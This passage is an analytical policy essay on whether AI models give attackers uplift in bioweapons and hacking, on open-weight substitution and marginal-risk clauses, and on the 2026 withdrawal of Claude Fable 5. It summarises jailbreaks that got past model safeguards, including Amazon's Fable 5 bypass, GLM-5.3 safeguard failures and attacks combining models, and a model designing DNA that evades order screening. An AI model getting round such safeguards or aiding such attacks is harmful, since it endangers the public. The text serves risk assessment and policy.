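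That pattern supports the sceptics' point about materials, which the laboratory trials could not test because the researchers supplied everything. Models may still help attackers a little with obtaining them. In an automated test, for two of ten dangerous pathogens, Mythos 5 designed workable DNA that would get past at least one of the methods suppliers use to screen orders. Specialists who tested the model on chemical weapons also singled out its help with planning purchases and avoiding detection. But carrying out such a plan is harder than writing it, and each purchase gives a supplier or the police a chance to notice.

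In September Anthropic judged that its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. This judgement is cautious, and no trial has shown a novice making a known weapon with such help. The company had earlier written that it was hard to be confident either way about Mythos Preview, and it applied its stricter safeguards anyway.

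### Cyberattacks

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory and few materials, so two of the sceptics' objections are much weaker here. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the first large trial, an experiment for AISI in which 157 lower-skilled people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. However, access to AI made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder challenges.

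Five months later, RAND's researchers had reached a very different conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They compared agents built on the models of April 2026 with people, and found that AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to those without special expertise. A novice using a chatbot has to understand the advice and carry it out, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself, so the novice's lack of skill matters less. But comparing agents with people does not measure how much better people hack when they direct an agent. A second randomised trial would measure that more directly.

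A contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests that skill still matters. Of the 1,078 teams that entered, 120 used agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. However, agents were not randomly assigned, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

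Models have since become much more capable. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, set GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break into real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability under its safety framework.

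The hackers who used ARTEX in the autumn of 2026 are further evidence that agents help people with little skill. Models may help less with crimes that consist mostly of persuasion. AISI tested 14 text-based models on long tasks that imitate real fraud, and MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the models gave little practical help, though open-weight models without safeguards posed a higher risk than closed ones. A fraudster can already write a convincing email, so a model that writes one adds less than a model that can find an unknown flaw in a network.

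### More attackers or worse attacks

Uplift to novices increases the number of people who can carry out an attack, while uplift to experts makes their attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The argument that wider use makes weak safeguards more dangerous depends mainly on uplift to novices, because nearly all new chatbot users are novices at virology. If the model cannot make them dangerous, another 100 million of them add almost nothing to the risk.

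Suppose that 100 people want to release a dangerous virus. Five are trained biologists, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, and the other 95 are novices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The experts account for 0.05 expected successful attacks and the novices for 0.0095. A model that doubles the experts' chances adds as much risk as one that raises the novices' chances more than sixfold. If it also helps the experts choose a deadlier virus, it adds even more.

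Most of the evidence suggests that models help experts more than novices. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's performance matched its user's scientific expertise, and in 2024 GPT-4 helped PhD biologists more than students. But nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of experts in a real laboratory, so there is less direct evidence about the group that may pose the greater danger. Agents could help both groups. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that they let novices use specialised biological software and help experts generate and test far more designs.

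The claim that few people want to cause mass harm is probably true, but no trial can test it because the participants are volunteers who mean no harm. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. This does not prove that the scientists wanted to hurt anyone, and the company may have missed other cases. But all five cases involved people with scientific training, so a company that watches only for beginners would miss people like them.

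### How quickly the results date

A finding that a model did not help novices goes out of date faster than a finding that it did, because a better model might still help them. If a model from 2025 did help novices, a better one will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards stop it.

| Evidence | Models | Date | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: novices, written tasks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 2025 | Newer models score higher on biology tests |
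| Hong and colleagues: novices, laboratory | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; GPT-5 in the last two weeks | Ended August 2025 | 2026 models avoid several of the errors |
| RAND: novices, hacking | Models of 2025 | Ended January 2026 | Agents can do much more of the work |
| Anthropic: biologists, virus protocol | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Anthropic: teams, attack plans | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
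| Irregular: models alone, hacking | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, a July 2026 model, beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology knowledge benchmarks. But high scores were already a poor predictor of laboratory success in 2025, so Sol's higher scores do not show how much more a novice could now achieve.

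Results on cyberattacks probably go out of date fastest. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete on its own with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months. If the faster pace has held, the length has more than quadrupled since RAND's trial of novices ended in January.

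### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

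The experts' forecasts fell back close to 0.3 percent when they assumed precautions that included safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This supports the fifth premise, but DNA screening would work even against someone with a jailbroken model, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to model safeguards.

The experts had expected models to reach these abilities in 2030 or later, but some models already had them when the institute published the survey. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the risk, without further precautions, had already risen.

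In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were public. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the three central tasks. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. They may forget how hard laboratory work is for beginners, or they may have less practice at forecasting.

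The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though models had already passed some of the tests that experts in the earlier survey expected to raise it to 1.5 percent. The two surveys asked different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so their results do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that experts' answers to hypothetical questions are an unreliable basis for policy. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

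After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of people with models succeed, compared with 5 percent of those without. This fivefold difference in success would roughly double their estimate of the risk, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The estimate may rise less than fivefold partly because the question includes accidental releases from laboratories, which have little to do with novices and chatbots.

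Three years without such an outbreak would be weak evidence about whether the annual risk is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent, because the chance of that happening is about 99 percent at the lower risk and still about 96 percent at the higher. Another laboratory trial would be more informative. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the original failures began with bad advice from the models.

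## Do safeguards matter if attackers can use another model?

Most trials of uplift compare a language model with the internet. But an attacker turned away by one company can also try another company's model. If that model is just as capable and easier to misuse, the first company's safeguards prevent little harm. According to this substitution argument, models do help attackers, but no single company's safeguards make much difference.

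Open-weight models are the main support for the argument that safeguards don't matter, because their developers can't withdraw them or ban anyone from using them. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it was no longer possible to confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

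Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it had trained to find security flaws. Z.ai said it would delay publishing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published these results, competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.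 On safety, it didn’t*.

### How rivals' safeguards entered company policies

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, helped make marginal risk a standard term. They asked how much open-weight models add to what people could already do with older technology, and found too little research to answer this for several kinds of misuse. They used the idea to ask for better evidence about open models, but companies that keep their models closed soon used it for another purpose.

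By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and which safeguards each one requires. At least six of the frameworks compared the company's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research nonprofit in London. These are the clauses of four companies as they stood that month:

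| Company and version | What a rival's model could change | Limits in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | The rival must pose a serious risk to the world; Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacks comparable ones | OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
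| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind might lower its security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" level only if an attack would not occur without that particular model | None |

Companies revise these documents often, sometimes broadening the clauses and sometimes narrowing them. Anthropic's first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, then dropped that sentence in September. Its remaining clause is narrower than the others because it concerns security against theft of the model, not refusals or classifiers.

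Suppose two companies release equally capable models, either of which could enable the same attack. Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, neither model is critical, because the attack could still occur using the other. Yet the attack may be far more likely than before the releases. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions, but requiring stronger safeguards than the weakest rival's does not prevent a general decline if that rival's safeguards keep getting weaker. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all attacks, OpenAI could meet this condition by stopping slightly more than half. If the rival's rate later drops to 30 percent, OpenAI could meet it by stopping slightly more than 30 percent, though it would still have to show that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully.

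### When a company can loosen its safeguards safely

Williams and colleagues argue that a company could match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. The researchers question whether attackers know enough and can switch easily, and they think it unlikely that combining models never helps.

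An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose 100 people plan an attack, and each has a 10 percent chance of success with a model's help and 2 percent without. A popular closed model has either strict safeguards that always hold or none. An equally capable open-weight model has no effective safeguards, but people can use it only if they know about it and can run it.

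| People able to use the open model | Expected successes, strict closed model | Expected successes, unguarded closed model | Attacks the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 60 | 6.8 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 95 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The substitution argument describes the last row. In the second row, the open model removes more than half of the safeguards' value, but they still prevent about three successful attacks. If the 60 people who can use the open model would have a 12 percent chance of success with both models, removing the safeguards would raise the expected number of successes to 11.2, so the safeguards prevent 4.4 successful attacks.

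More attackers know about widely used models. Nearly everyone who might ask a chatbot for help has heard of ChatGPT, and many already have an account. Fewer have heard of GLM-5.3, and fewer still know that it rarely refuses. A novice may also choose a famous model over a more capable one. The same weak safeguards are therefore more dangerous on a widely used model than on an obscure one, because some of the attackers they fail to stop would never have looked for an alternative.

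Switching models takes little effort and can save money for people who already know what they are doing. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) used a standard tool built for OpenAI's interface to try a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before it became open-weight. The model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

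Those prices are for services that the developers run themselves, where they can still monitor and ban users. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model on rented or stolen machines, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Switching models is therefore hardest for a novice who wants to avoid leaving evidence, and easy for an organised criminal group.

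Attackers can also gain from combining models. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which showed that two models with different strengths can enable harm that neither would enable alone. Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 also depended on a second, less capable model. An open-weight model can therefore make a well-guarded model more useful to an attacker, which is a reason to strengthen the guarded model's safeguards.

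This reasoning does not cover harm to ordinary users. Someone in a mental health crisis does not search for the chatbot with the weakest safeguards. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users answers such people badly, and one with a billion users lowers its standards to match. About a hundred times as many people are then exposed to bad answers, even if nobody switches chatbots. A competitor's poor standards are therefore no reason to relax these safeguards.

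A company would also need to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. In May 2025 Anthropic could not be certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed one of its thresholds, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Judging a competitor's closed model is harder, because the competitor may exaggerate what the model can do or keep some of its safeguards secret. Either would make loosening the company's own safeguards seem safer than it is.

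This difficulty mostly disappears with open-weight models, because anyone can test them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On that evidence, GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute for the best closed models, so its weak safeguards were not a good reason to loosen the safeguards on those models.

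### Ten small steps

A company that reports a small marginal risk may be comparing its model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen call these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline might allow only the technology of 2023. Alaga and Chen found that companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

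Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each increases the existing risk by 5 percent. Together they increase the original risk by about 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

| Release | Increase over the models already available | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

If every company refuses to release a model that increases risk by more than 10 percent, all ten models pass on the post-AI baseline, but the second release already exceeds the limit on the pre-AI baseline. Companies can also make each increase look smaller by releasing models more often. If they split each of the ten steps into four, each release adds about 1.2 percent, but the total increase is the same.

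The pre-AI baseline also has a weakness, because once other companies have raised the risk by 63 percent, a company cannot lower it by withholding its new model. The post-AI baseline is better for judging the direct effect of one release, and the pre-AI baseline for judging whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

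The companies know about the problem. All six whose frameworks refer to competitors belonged in 2025 to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that marginal assessments may lead to "risk creep". It also explains that companies hesitate to use a fixed standard because it could hold back a careful developer while a careless one carries on. The report leaves open the choice between marginal assessments and a fixed standard.

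### The case against comparing oneself with rivals

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways these comparisons could lower safety standards. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer weakens its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing customers, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them. In the "boiling frog" version, each company takes a small step that looks reasonable on its own, and the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

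This reasoning is rare in other industries. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths. European transport rules do use a relative standard, but it requires new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The AI clauses instead let a company lower its safeguards towards those of its least safe rival.

The law may also reject the excuse that attackers could have used another model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that all of them helped to cause.

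A critic on an online forum attacked the idea of marginal risk in AI policy more sharply, calling it an excuse. The critic imagined a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and has such poor security that it runs a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. Finding a second laboratory that is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The critic added that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's share of the danger should be at least a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the total is a serious risk of human extinction.

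One reader replied that the last developer's share can be much smaller than that. In the reader's example, each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI built has a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.3 percent with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

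The critic accepted the correction and pointed out that the simple division works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total is about 2.97 percent, and the third developer adds almost exactly a third of it. The risks may not be independent, though, because developers use similar technology. If one company's methods turn out to be safe, the others' probably will too.

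Another reader objected that people who work at AI companies don't usually justify their work by its small marginal risk, but believe they improve the odds of a good outcome. The critic replied that they were criticizing the policy, not anyone's motives. If everyone judges each release by its marginal risk, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

That is a good objection to marginal risk as a rule for an entire industry. It is less convincing for a single company deciding what to do now, because an open-weight model stays available whatever the company decides. But if a large developer loosens its safeguards, its rivals can cite the change as a reason to loosen theirs, so an honest estimate of its marginal risk would have to include that effect. None of the four clauses directly requires such an estimate, although OpenAI's condition about staying more protective than the rival mentions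 a race to the bottom.

### How far open models trail

The substitution argument assumes that an equally capable model is available, but for the best closed models there usually isn't one for some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

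Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The lag on launch day therefore understates the delay attackers usually face.

The delay is longer in hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

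| Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Time of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Lee and Barry |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to complete a long chain of steps on its own, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had few such networks and considers that result weaker evidence. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so by July the open models seemed to be catching up.

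The gap between open-weight and closed models does not seem to have narrowed much since then. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi was thus about five months behind in long attacks, compared with about two months in general ability at its release.

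General comparisons also vary. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's own index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public benchmarks, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

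### What a few months are worth

The lag gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model with no effective safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own, arrived less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

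A security fix protects users only once it reaches their computers. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the time between Firefox's developers publishing a fix and users receiving it. Anyone can read the published fix and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced a working attack each time, for about $1,000 per release. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user visited a malicious page. Firefox has about 200 million users, according to the researchers' summary of the work.

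The value of delaying attackers depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find 10,000 serious flaws, and defenders repair 2,000 a month. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after three months, 4,000 flaws remain for attackers to use. If it arrives after six months, none remain. But if attackers can jailbreak the closed model in its first week, they can use nearly all 10,000, however long the open-weight model takes to arrive.

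For the companies with the most capable models, the best answer to the substitution argument is that their safeguards limit misuse during the months before an equal substitute exists. The argument is much stronger for a model that open-weight rivals have already matched. Strict safeguards on such a model may only prevent misuse by people who don't know about the alternatives.

A head start also helps less in biology. Software companies can repair a flaw for millions of people in a few days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population would probably take more than a few months. A few months might be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders, if a government had already prepared the rules.

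Some people think the danger from open-weight models has been exaggerated. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more security incidents, but he thought risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly.

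"Black October" then brought a flood of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult adjustment. Lambert also points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

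A quiet month after a model's release is not strong evidence that the release was harmless, because criminals need time to build a new model into their tools and victims often discover break-ins much later. The rise in AI-assisted attacks over the following months is also hard to interpret. It began just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but criminals were already using ARTEX by then. Disclosures of new flaws can even be good news, because defenders use the same models to find them.

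### What attackers choose

The attackers whom British officials described in November used both open-weight models and resold access to closed commercial models. They would have had little reason to use the closed ones if open-weight models were perfect substitutes. Nobody has published a count of how many attackers chose each.

The best-documented attacks before GLM-5.2 used a closed model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* refers to two cases that Anthropic described, including an espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking. Saxe expects criminals to gain a great deal from models as capable as GLM-5.2 that they can run privately, without a company monitoring their use.

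The documented cases are a biased sample. Anthropic can examine what people do with Claude, but no company sees the requests that an attacker sends to a model on a private machine. Even if most attackers had moved to open-weight models, the detailed public accounts would still be mainly about closed ones. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's tools, as they did with ARTEX, but only when the attacker was careless enough to leave traces.

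The market for resold access is more informative, because its customers pay for access they could partly replace by downloading a free model. Some may simply want to avoid setting up their own machines. Others presumably want the better model, as one would expect if open-weight models trail by half a year in hacking. A buyer of resold access avoids identity checks and can replace a banned account, but every request still goes through the company's classifiers, so the strength of those classifiers still matters for these attackers.

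## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that attackers could already get everything the jailbreak gave them from weaker public models. The dispute was therefore about the substitution argument, and it led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

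### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Only a few vetted partners had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

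The shutdown also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. On 26 June the government let some US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it. According to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed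 or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What officials feared

Officials feared that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards would give the public the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. When someone jailbreaks a weak model, its limited abilities restrict the damage. But Fable 5's safeguards protected a model that Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A technique that has exposed only minor flaws might expose serious ones once more people have tried it, so a government might reasonably act before anyone demonstrates the worst case.

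Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the officials' account, in which Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

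The Executive Brief also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If so, the government had a much stronger reason to act within hours. But Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was a case of distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The lack of other cases is weak evidence against Semafor's report, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and cannot describe misuse it missed, and because Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months.

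The order was poorly suited to the danger officials described, because American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Sacks said he hoped Fable would return to general release after a fix, and it did.

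### What Anthropic and outside experts found

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little marginal risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the jailbreak as narrow. It said that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

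Anthropic later reported that, in more detailed tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. The company gave no success rates, so some models may have needed many more attempts than others.

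The tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. A technique that gets past safeguards to obtain something trivial may also work for something dangerous. To find out whether this one would, testers would have to try it on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities and only got the model to answer requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities, though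 it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She described the official reaction as "way out of line" with the report's contents (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. Other cybersecurity experts also urged the government to lift the ban, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

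Officials, several of them unnamed, made most of the public case for the order. Two safeguard researchers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), give the officials' concern some support. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, they argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects. They give the Fable 5 case as an example, though they call that jailbreak "alleged".

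Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. That finding is a reason to worry about safeguards in general, but not evidence about what Amazon's technique could have done.

### The price of the fix

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

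The fix caused more false positives for programmers. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak unlocked only routine defensive work, the classifier prevented very little harm, and its main benefit was helping to get the model back online. If the officials were right, the extra false positives were a minor drawback compared with the benefit of closing a serious vulnerability.

Anthropic also objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out only three days, so the figure presumably counts everyone with access, including many who had not yet tried it. The number of users is an argument against withdrawal here, because a shutdown disrupts more work when more people rely on the model.

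The officials' argument depended much less on the exact number of users than on whether the public had access. Opening a model to the public when only a few vetted partners have used it gives almost every potential attacker access at once. Another 100 million ordinary users after that would add far less danger.

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies. That is plausible, because testers regularly find such jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But the proof does not show how hard a jailbreak is to find or how much harm it could do. Governments need some way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

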